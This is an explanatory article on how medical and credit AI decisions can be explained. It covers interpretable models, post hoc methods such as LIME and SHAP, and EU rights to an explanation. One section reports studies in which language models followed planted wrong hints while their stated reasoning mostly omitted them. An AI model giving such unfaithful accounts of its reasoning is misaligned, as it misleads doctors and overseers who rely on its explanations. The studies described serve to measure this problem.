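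The project also tested a system that learned readable rules, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma in the data did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent people with asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked well. Caruana (2017) adds in a set of slides that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent such patients home without the care that had lowered their risk.

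The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They could have repaired it, for example by retraining it without the asthma patients, but they didn't know what else it had got wrong. Perhaps pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, in which case the network might have recommended sending them home too. The team chose logistic regression for use with patients, even though it was less accurate. That model had also learned that asthma was protective, but they could fix this by changing a single weight.

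Two decades later, the additive model found the asthma pattern again in the old data. It also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. An expert can delete such a term or redraw it to raise the risk. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers believe that the old neural network had also learned about chest pain and heart disease. They inferred this from the data and did not see it in the network, but it seems likely.

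Ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed the problem. The patients with asthma in the test data had received intensive care too, so a model that predicted they would survive was usually right. Correcting the model could even lower its measured accuracy. Caruana (2022) notes that the original model is good for a health insurer, which wants to know who will die under the care people normally get, but needs repair before it guides treatment.

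More targeted tests of the neural network would have revealed the pattern only if someone had thought to test asthma, whereas people found it in the interpretable model without looking for it. They still needed medical knowledge to recognise it as dangerous, and they only suspected that the patterns for chest pain and chronic lung disease were the same kind of error. Such a pattern would be much easier to miss among the 4,456 terms of the readmission model.

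### Rudin's argument against explained black boxes

Rudin concludes that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of adding explanations to black boxes. Her central argument is that a post hoc explanation is either unreliable or makes the black box unnecessary. If the explanation agrees with the black box only 90 percent of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and nobody knows which. If it always agreed, developers could discard the black box and use the explanation as their model.

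This argument is convincing for explanations that try to imitate the whole model, which is how Rudin defines "explanation", but less so for narrower claims. "The model does not use your postcode" can be completely true without being able to replace the model. But a patient who asks why her risk is high needs a fuller explanation, and the argument applies again to that.

Rudin's practical objections concern the people who use scores. US judges use a commercial tool called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It ignores how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Similarly, a doctor who learns something about a patient that isn't in the record can't tell whether a black box's estimate already reflects it indirectly, or how far to adjust the estimate. COMPAS also needs more than 130 entries per person. If clerks get 1 percent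 of them wrong, almost three quarters of the forms will contain at least one error.

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs. Her best-known example is a list of three rules, based on age, sex and past offences, that predicts re-arrest in one Florida county about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary model. However, she also says that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison is therefore a good argument against paying for a secret model, but it is little evidence of how much accuracy complexity adds.

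Her work on New York City's electrical grid is more relevant. The algorithms her team tried there differed by at most 1 percent in performance. The larger gains came from reading the models, noticing errors in the data and fixing them.

Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect accurate interpretable models. Many different models often fit a limited dataset almost equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that at least one is simple. If she is right, the argument should be strongest for outcomes that are hard to predict, such as whether a patient will be readmitted. It is weaker where data are plentiful and the right answer is clear, as when a program identifies the object in a photograph.

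She proposes two possible rules. The stricter one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

### How much accuracy interpretable models lose on patient data

In the readmission study, the additive model had an AUC of 0.783, practically the same as the best black box tested and well above logistic regression's 0.752. On the pneumonia data it scored 0.858, slightly better than the best black box's 0.849. Caruana and colleagues did not include a neural network in this comparison. But the networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by only about 0.02 on the same patients, and the additive model beat it by 0.014, so the additive model and the networks must have performed about equally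 well.

Newer results are a little less favourable to interpretable models. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets by their F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and missed cases. On six of them, the best interpretable model scored 0.004 to 0.064 lower than XGBoost, a widely used black box that combines many decision trees. On the seventh, it scored 0.002 higher. The paper's own interpretable model never scored more than 0.001 below an ordinary neural network.

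These figures depend on what counts as interpretable. XNNTab is itself a neural network, built so that people can read the features it uses, and it is much harder to follow than CURB-65. On one dataset, XGBoost scored 0.974, XNNTab 0.955 and logistic regression only 0.358. A developer who had tried only logistic regression would have wrongly concluded that the task needed a black box.

Developers can't easily tell in advance which interpretable model will work best. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Additive models and methods that search for a short equation were usually best at predicting a number. For sorting cases into two groups, such as patients who will or won't be readmitted, no method was reliably ahead, and the characteristics of the data were little help in choosing one. The study included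 no black boxes, so it can't measure the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, but it suggests that developers should try several interpretable models before giving up on them.

Other researchers disagree about how additive models compare with black boxes. Billa and colleagues cite earlier work on these models as strong evidence against a trade-off, while *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) reports that newer additive models often lag behind XGBoost and some neural networks. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) offers an explanation that fits both findings. Additive models compete well with neural networks on tables of data, particularly small ones, but fall behind when the outcome depends on combinations of many inputs. For example, a model that adds up the effects of single inputs and pairs can't fully represent a danger that arises only when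 a patient with failing kidneys takes two particular drugs together.

For tables of patient data, then, the loss of accuracy is usually small, sometimes zero and occasionally serious. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) argues that models which are interpretable by design are often preferable for high-stakes decisions like these, since post hoc explanations may misrepresent the model's reasoning. Rudin's weaker rule looks easy to defend here. It would require some extra work from developers, including longer training for some methods, and the hospital would learn how much accuracy it gained by using an opaque model.

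### Images and text

This approach is much harder to apply to a scan or a doctor's letter, because the individual inputs mean so little. A curve showing how the brightness of one pixel affects the predicted risk of cancer would be easy to read but useless.

Rudin's answer is to build interpretability into the neural network. Her colleagues designed one that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training images. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the head, throat and feathers resemble those of sparrows in those images. A weighted sum of these similarities determines the classification, so the comparisons are the model's actual calculation. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black-box networks they are based on. But they are still partly black boxes, because they learn their own measure of similarity. Such a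 network can show a doctor that one shadow on a scan resembles another, but not in what respect.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) are more pessimistic in *Justifiability and AI*. They argue that interpretable models are difficult to build for images and text, and that some complex models may have no equally good simple alternative. They worry about this particularly with the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and image generators. They don't support the claim with measurements, but it fits the general finding, also reported in *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures*, that deep neural networks usually perform best where data are plentiful. A hospital that insisted on an interpretable model for reading scans would probably have to accept one that is less accurate or only partly interpretable.

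Some tasks can be divided between an opaque model and an explainable one. The inputs to the pneumonia model included findings from chest X-rays, such as a collapsed lung. A hospital could use an opaque network to detect a collapsed lung and pass the finding to an additive model that estimates the risk. The doctor still wouldn't know how the network reached its finding, but she could check the X-ray herself and see exactly how much the finding added to the risk score.

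## Methods that explain a black box after the fact

A developer who can't understand a model by inspecting it can still experiment on it, for example by changing a patient's data, running the model again and comparing the outputs. Many post hoc methods do this systematically, but they differ in which changes they make, how they summarise the results and how faithful their explanations are. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output. An unfaithful explanation can be clear and medically sensible, so a doctor can't detect the problem just by reading it.

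Suppose a model estimates the risk of an illness from two factors, A and B, which a patient either has or lacks. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Factors present | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| A only | 20% |
| B only | 14% |
| Both | 40% |

One patient has both factors, A and B, so the model estimates her risk at 40 percent. From a baseline of 10 percent, A alone adds 10 points and B alone adds 4, which would bring her to 24 percent. The other 16 points arise only when the two factors occur together, and each method has to assign them somehow.

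### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the black box's behaviour on similar cases. LIME describes the case as a set of parts that can be present or absent, such as symptoms in a record, words in a letter or patches of an image. It makes many copies with some of the parts switched off and runs them through the black box. Each copy gets a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. LIME then fits a linear model to the outputs with these weights, using only a few of the parts, and the model's coefficients are the explanation. In one example, a black box predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the lack of fatigue as evidence against it.

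The patient with two factors has only four possible copies, counting the original. If each missing factor halves a copy's weight, the best-fitting sum gives about 21 points to A and 15 to B. If all four copies count equally, it gives 18 and 12. The figures approach 26 and 20 as the fit relies more on the closest copies. All three results are correctly calculated, but the developer chooses σ, which sets the weights, and the patient would see only the result.

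Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum may fit badly if the model's behaviour is very irregular close to the case. LIME can at least measure and report the fit. The choice of parts also limits what an explanation can express. For example, a list of image patches cannot reveal that a model labels photographs as "retro" because of their sepia tint. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that fitting a LIME explanation involves several sources of uncertainty.

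Still, the method has uncovered real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 percent accuracy. LIME showed that one prediction relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. The researchers could confirm this in the training data, where "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the examples, 99 percent of them in the atheism class. Developers can often check an explanation this way before acting on it, but patients usually can't.

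Babic and colleagues object that LIME only rationalises a decision. LIME fits a separate linear approximation around each case, so two people whom the same model turns down for a loan may receive explanations with different coefficients. That alone is not a fault, since A does add 26 points for a patient who has B and only 10 for one who doesn't. A more serious problem is that matching the black box's output doesn't prove that LIME's sum reflects how the black box calculated it.

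### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for splitting a joint cost or gain, such as the fare for a shared taxi. SHAP starts from a baseline prediction, adds the inputs one at a time and records how much each one changes the prediction. The change depends on the order in which the inputs are added, so SHAP averages over every possible order.

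| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 10 (from 10% to 20%) | 20 (from 20% to 40%) | 30 |
| B, then A | 26 (from 14% to 40%) | 4 (from 10% to 14%) | 30 |
| Average | 18 | 12 | 30 |

The general formula for the credit due to input *i* is:

> φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, *S* is a set of inputs that doesn't include *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's prediction given only the inputs in *S*. The sum covers every such set, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those inputs come before *i*. For A, the formula gives ½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (40 − 14) = 18.

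The shares always add up to the 30-point rise because every order starts at 10 percent and ends at 40 percent. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of shares, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the shares add up to the prediction, an absent input gets a share of zero, and an input's share never falls when a change to the model makes that input count for more.

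Removing one factor at a time gives a different answer. The risk falls by 26 points without A and by 20 without B. These add up to 46 because the 16 joint points are counted twice. SHAP splits the joint points equally between the two factors. This is a reasonable convention, but a doctor can easily misread it. If she sees that A contributed 18 points, she may conclude that the patient's score would be 22 percent without A, when the model would return 14 percent.

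Ten inputs have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so programs usually estimate the average over them. Programs also need a way to represent a missing input. They commonly fill it in with values from other patients, as if the inputs were independent, which can produce impossible cases like a pregnant 80-year-old. The explanation then depends partly on the model's output for those cases.

### Counterfactual explanations

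A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), this has become the standard approach in machine learning research to helping people understand decisions about them. A program finds the explanation by searching for the smallest change to the person's data that reverses the decision:

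> minimise ‖v‖ such that decision(x + v) ≠ decision(x)

The person's data are *x*, the change is *v*, and ‖*v*‖ is its size. Somebody has to define that size, for example by deciding whether ten years of age is a bigger change than one degree of fever. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) notes that most programs search with shortcuts such as evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly vary the best candidates so far. These programs therefore find a close alternative but not necessarily the closest.

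Suppose the hospital's software raises an alarm when the risk score reaches 25 percent. The patient's score would be 14 percent without A and 20 percent without B, so removing either factor would have prevented the alarm. Both counterfactuals are true and each changes one factor, so someone must choose which to tell her. A developer might prefer the one about A, because removing A lowers the score further. But if A is her age and B is a drug she could stop taking, the counterfactual about B is more useful to her.

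### What the numbers leave out

These calculations use only the model's outputs, so they can't show whether 40 percent is correct. If only 15 percent of patients with both factors fell ill, the SHAP shares would still be 18 and 12, and removing either factor would still cancel the alarm. The hospital can find such an error only by comparing predictions with what happened to patients.

The numbers also don't show whether A and B cause the illness. A perfectly faithful explanation of the pneumonia model would show that asthma lowers the predicted risk of death, but a doctor would be wrong to conclude that asthma protects patients.

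An explanation can also be entirely faithful to the model and still be bad advice. The patient may be unable to change either factor, and changing an input won't necessarily change her health. If a model uses temperature to predict sepsis, paracetamol might lower her fever and her risk score while the infection continues.

### Heat maps and the scrambling test

The usual explanation for a model's output on a scan is a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that mattered most. The simplest kind uses gradients to calculate how much the model's score would change if each pixel changed slightly, and highlights the pixels with the largest effects. GradCAM does a similar calculation on the coarser features in one of the network's last layers. Guided Backprop works backwards through the network from the score to the pixels, setting negative values to zero along the way. If the highlighted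 area lies over a tumour, a radiologist may assume that the network recognised the tumour.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random values, layer by layer from the output end, until nothing learned remained. The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed substantially. Those from Guided Backprop, alone or combined with GradCAM, hardly changed, so they can't have been showing what the network had learned. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without any training.

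Some of the other maps were misleading in a subtler way. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one. After the researchers scrambled several layers of the network, the method's maps still showed the outline of a bird, but they no longer matched the originals on which pixels counted for the prediction and which against it. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, which would look plausible to a viewer.

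The original sanity-check experiments used everyday photographs and images of clothing and digits, so their results don't show how often heat maps mislead radiologists. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the test's outcome depends on the images and the task. Guided Backprop passed a modified version in which only one of several objects determined the label. Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to maps from a new kind of image model. Passing the test doesn't show that a map is accurate, because a map can depend on the model's weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

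### Disagreement between methods

Explanation methods often give conflicting accounts of the same prediction. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84 percent of the data scientists interviewed ran into such conflicts in their daily work. In the two-factor example, the conflict is harmless because SHAP and one-at-a-time removal measure different things, and anyone can check both against the four outputs. Nobody can list every output of a model with a thousand inputs, so it is much harder to tell whether two explanations measure different things or one of them is wrong.

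*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This would make explanations somewhat less confusing for users, but methods that agree can still all be wrong.

Explanations can also change when developers retrain a model on the same data. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give the example of a credit model that uses income and the debt-to-income ratio, which are closely correlated. The model can predict about equally well by relying mainly on either, and the random starting point of training may decide which. If developers retrained the model 20 times, SHAP might rank income first in about half the runs and the debt-to-income ratio first in the rest. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets.

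They also proved that no method can avoid this entirely. Suppose one model relies more on income and an equally good one relies more on the debt ratio. A ranking of the two factors that stays the same for both models must be wrong about one of the models, unless it ranks the factors equally. They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

The proposed remedy is to train at least 25 models and average their SHAP values, which reduces such reversals to below 1 percent and reports ties where inputs are interchangeable. This works well for a developer who wants to know which inputs tend to matter. But only one model scored the patient, and the average may not describe that model accurately. The result also concerns rankings of inputs across a whole model, so it doesn't measure how often the explanation of a single case would change.

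### What researchers have proved about SHAP and its relatives

Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk from body temperature alone. Its average prediction is 10 percent, and it predicts 20 percent for a patient at 39°C, so SHAP attributes the 10-point difference to her temperature. The predicted risk might be rising at 39°C, or it might have peaked at 38.5°C and be falling. The SHAP value is 10 points in both cases, so a doctor can't tell from it whether a slightly lower temperature would reduce the predicted risk.

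Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of this. It covers feature attribution methods, which give each input a share of the credit, if they meet two conditions. The shares must add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, and when a model simply adds separate effects, each input must get the credit for its own effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both qualify. If the model could be any of a reasonably rich class, which includes ordinary neural networks, anyone who uses such shares to work out how it responds to a change in one input faces this limit:

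> sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the chance of ruling it out when the model doesn't. Each is taken for the model for which it is lowest. Tossing a coin gives a sensitivity and specificity that add up to exactly 1.

A worst-case theorem might matter little in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each and tested whether explanation methods could tell if raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

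One proposal is for developers to test a model for the specific behavior that concerns them by running it many times. For instance, a developer might worry that a model reacts to a watermark on X-rays. By one estimate, about 20,000 runs could check ten watermark pixels with no false alarms and a better than 90 percent chance of detecting a reaction, provided the model's output can't change too abruptly.

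More recent proofs extend the problem to other methods. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) defines an explanation as informative if it narrows down how the model might behave on other cases, beyond what the prediction already reveals. Gradients and counterfactuals fail this test if the model could be any smooth function, and SHAP fails if it could be a decision tree of any size. These methods become informative once the recipient knows the model is simple enough, for example that its decision tree has only a few levels or its output changes gradually.

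Günther and colleagues suspect that a model has useful explanations for every case only if it is already simple. This supports Rudin's preference for interpretable models, although a trained network may behave more regularly than the theory accounts for. A developer who relies on that regularity would have to demonstrate it with more than a SHAP chart.

### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

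Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two reasons for wanting an explanation. Someone who accepts a decision may want to know how to get a better one next time, while someone who thinks it is mistaken needs evidence to overturn it. They argue that popular methods give very little of that evidence, even to someone whose intuitions about the case are correct.

Suppose a counterfactual shows the patient that the alarm would not have sounded if her blood pressure had been one point higher. She reasonably thinks that two people this similar should get the same decision. If she is right, the model is wrong about one of them, but the mistake may be failing to sound the alarm for the other person. LIME provides even weaker evidence. It might show that asking for a larger loan improves an applicant's chances, which seems absurd to him. If he is right and LIME's sum fits the model well enough, at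 least one of the model's probabilities near his case is inaccurate, but the error may be too small to affect any decision.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove these limits for counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors, a method that looks for a rule sufficient to produce the decision. They mention SHAP only briefly, but the work of Bilodeau and colleagues gives little reason to expect SHAP to do better. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) point out in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that whoever supplies an explanation can also shape it.

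Freiesleben and colleagues recommend three other kinds of evidence. The first is an error in the person's data, which she can find if she can see her record and test the model with corrected values. The second is relevant facts she might submit that the model didn't use. The third is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose a hospital trains 20 models by the same procedure, and 12 raise the alarm for her while 8 don't. Whichever answer the data support, at least 8 of the 20 must be wrong. If the hospital's own model is in effect a random pick from such models, the chance that it is wrong about her is at least 40 percent.

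This is much more useful to her than a list of influential inputs, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the model. But the hospital has to train and check many models, which costs more. The figure also measures only disagreement between the models, so it can be zero when they all make the same mistake.

### Language models' stated reasoning

A language model can write its own explanation. It produces text in small pieces, each based on the text so far, so reasoning written before the answer, called a chain of thought, can influence the answer. But some pattern in the question may have led the model to the same answer without the reasoning, in which case the reasoning only accompanies the answer. If the model writes the explanation after the answer, the explanation can't have influenced it.

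*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi et al., 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of US medical licensing exams. The models answered 86 to 92 percent correctly. For each step of a model's stated reasoning, the researchers then blanked out the matching part of the question and asked again. This changed the answer for only about 10 percent of the steps.

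Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with six other language models, including two medical ones, on 150 questions. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, and deleting a named concept from the question changed the answer in 23.3 percent of cases. In one question, a newborn girl had a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and cited her facial features among its reasons. Deleting those features did not change its answer, but deleting the heart defect did.

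These percentages probably exaggerate how unfaithful the reasoning is. In the two-factor example, suppose the alarm went off at 12 percent. Removing A would leave the risk at 14 percent and removing B would leave it at 20, so the alarm would sound either way. Both factors would count as irrelevant in this kind of test, even though removing them together would stop the alarm. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, and a model that used them all could still reach that diagnosis if any one of them were removed.

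Bolla and colleagues found that 21 percent of the concepts cited for correct answers changed the answer when altered, compared with 40 percent for incorrect answers. They suspect that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. But the test itself may explain the difference, because a model that is unsure of its answer may switch after almost any change to the question, and the switch would count as faithfulness.

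Afolabi and colleagues obtained clearer evidence by adding a hint to the question, such as a statement that option B was correct. When the hint was wrong, the models gave the suggested answer 74 to 85 percent of the time, though they had rarely been wrong without it. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and those from ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. Following a hint may be sensible if the user seems to know the answer, but an explanation that leaves it out hides the reason the answer changed. In a hospital, a referral letter that names a suspected disease could have the same effect, and the doctor might mistake the model's answer for an independent opinion.

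Agreement between models doesn't solve the problem either. In the study by Bolla and colleagues, pairs of models gave the same answer 81 percent of the time but shared only about 9 percent of the concepts they cited. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of existing tests, argues that checking whether reasoning is correct and complete can't establish that it is faithful, because a model can give a perfect argument that played no part in its answer. The review describes the removal test by Afolabi and colleagues as the closest to a solution so far, but notes that it was small and used only multiple-choice questions.

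An unfaithful explanation can still contain good reasons. A cleft palate and a heart defect are evidence for DiGeorge syndrome whether or not the model used them, and a doctor can check both against the patient's record. But she can't assume that the absence of either one would have affected the model's output.

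## The legal right to an explanation

People sometimes have a legal right to know why an AI system counted against them. In the European Union, the oldest such right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations use personal data. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation can make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can contest the result, give their point of view and ask for a human to intervene. The rules are stricter for decisions that use health data, which need the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest recognised in law.

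Article 15(1)(h) lets her ask the organisation for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, and about its significance and likely consequences for her. For years, lawyers disagreed about whether those words entitled her to the reasons for the decision about her or only to a general description of the system.

### The dispute over the wording

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) traces the debate to a 2016 paper by Goodman and Flaxman and the reply by Wachter and her colleagues, who denied that the right existed. They pointed out that the GDPR mentions "an explanation of the decision reached" only in Recital 71, which is part of the preamble and isn't binding by itself. Article 22 lists the recital's other safeguards but leaves this one out. Article 15 does refer to "the logic involved", but the same phrase appears in Articles 13 and 14, which generally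 apply when an organisation obtains the data, before it has decided anything. Wachter and her colleagues argued that an explanation given at that point can only be general, so the phrase must mean a general account in Article 15 too.

Selbst and Powles replied that information is meaningful only if a person can do something with it, such as contest a decision. This is the stronger argument, because a person who doesn't know why a decision went against her can hardly say what was wrong with it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the bloc's highest court, eventually adopted much the same reasoning. *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design* (Loredan, 2026) still calls the requirement controversial, but since 2025 the debate has mostly been about what the explanation must contain.

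### SCHUFA and the meaning of "decision"

The CJEU interprets EU law at the request of national courts, which then decide the cases themselves. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that the court first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The judgment is better known as SCHUFA, after a German company that sells credit scores. SCHUFA matches a person to a group with similar characteristics and predicts that the person will behave as the group did.

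A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods but, citing trade secrecy, refused to say which factors it had used or how it weighted them. It also said that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

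That defence would have left her without an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have owed her one because it had not made the decision, and the lender generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. To close this gap, the CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The restrictions in Article 22 therefore applied to SCHUFA, which could calculate such scores only under one of the exceptions.

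The ruling could also apply to health care. Suppose a vendor calculated the risk score for a European hospital, and no doctor considered patients below the 55th percentile. The score alone would determine the outcome for those patients, so it would probably count as a decision. The answer is less clear for patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, whom a doctor considers individually, because it depends on how closely the doctor follows the score. A doctor who follows it almost every time resembles the banks. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) warns in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* that people may "rubber stamp" a computer's recommendation because they lack the time, context or skill to judge the case. He adds that many of the risks of discrimination are similar for fully and partly automated decisions, although the law treats the two differently.

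### Dun & Bradstreet Austria and the content of an explanation

In the second case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit insufficient. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic involved, and the firm went to court, claiming that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more. It lost in 2019, when the court found that CK could not understand her score from the firm's statement that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

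The firm gave her nothing further. When CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city replied that the firm had already done enough. She sued again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what information the firm owed her. He listed her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. He also wanted the firm to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its account. That account was suspect because the information she had received showed very good credit, while the actual assessment had found her unable to afford €10 a month.

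The Vienna court asked the CJEU what the law required, and the CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system works and of the result it produced. The organisation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise, easy to follow, and clear about which of their data the organisation used. Its main purpose is to let people use their rights to express a view and contest the decision.

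Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of a system doesn't excuse the organisation from explaining it. The firm also had to explain why its actual assessment differed from the favourable result it had shown CK.

The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court might find it sufficient for the firm to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The firm might say, for example, that it would have rated her creditworthy if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. If she had in fact lived there for four years, she could have the record corrected and ask for a new assessment. If the record was right, she could argue that the length of her stay is weak evidence of whether she can pay €10 a month,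 but she could not learn from the counterfactual whether she was right.

A firm that can run its model repeatedly can find counterfactuals without understanding the model, so the judgment doesn't amount to a ban on opaque systems. But accepting counterfactuals as explanations may be hard to reconcile with the requirement to describe what the firm "actually applied". A counterfactual can be true while omitting most of what produced the score, and a firm with several to choose from can present the least embarrassing one. The judges said only that the Vienna court "could" accept this kind of information, so another court might reasonably ask for more.

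### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if it would reveal a company's trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person can see. Protecting the secret can limit what the person learns, but it should not be a reason to withhold all information.

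This also deals with part of the expert's plan for checking the firm's account. CK has no automatic right to other customers' scores, but a court can examine them to see whether the firm treated her as it claims. The court might need its own expert, as the Vienna court did, and the customer has to start a dispute before anyone checks the scores.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation that applies even when a decision isn't fully automated. Article 86, which Holistic AI's *Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* reproduces, covers decisions that a deployer makes based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, and she must consider that effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of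 the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

She is therefore entitled to an explanation of the decision, which is not quite the same as an explanation of the model. If an agency refuses her home care, it might explain that the software placed her in a low-need group, and that an official confirmed this after reading a nurse's report that she could dress and cook for herself. The agency could write that without understanding the software. But if the official had only accepted the grouping, the grouping would be the main element of the decision, and to answer honestly the agency would have to say something about what produced it.

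Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure such as water and electricity. The list is organised by use and includes relatively few health systems.

| Use of the system | Does Article 86 apply? |
|---|---|
| Deciding on eligibility for essential public benefits and services, including health care, for a public authority | Yes |
| Assessing risks and setting prices for life or health insurance | Yes |
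| Sorting emergency calls, dispatching ambulances or triaging emergency patients | Yes |
| Finding tumours on a scan | No, unless the system also has a listed use |
| Warning a ward that a patient may have sepsis | No, unless the system also has a listed use |
| Recommending a cancer treatment to a doctor | No, unless the system also has a listed use |

Many systems in the last three rows will still be high-risk because they are medical devices that need an outside body's approval, but they fall into that category under the Act's rules on regulated products, not under Annex III. This article could therefore entitle a patient to an explanation of her insurance premium but not of the cancer diagnosis that raised it. A system listed in Annex III can also fall outside the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, unless it profiles people.

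Under the July 2026 amendment, the Act's duties for Annex III uses start on 2 December 2027, eight months before those for AI in regulated products. A case under Article 86 would be difficult to win before the rules that classify systems as high-risk take effect, although someone might argue that the article already applies because it is in a different chapter from those duties.

Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. One such law is the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). It lets a borrower ask for a clear explanation and a human review whenever her credit assessment involves automated processing. This trigger is much broader than the GDPR's, because a lender can't avoid it by having an employee make the final decision.

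### Duties in the United States, South Korea and the United Kingdom

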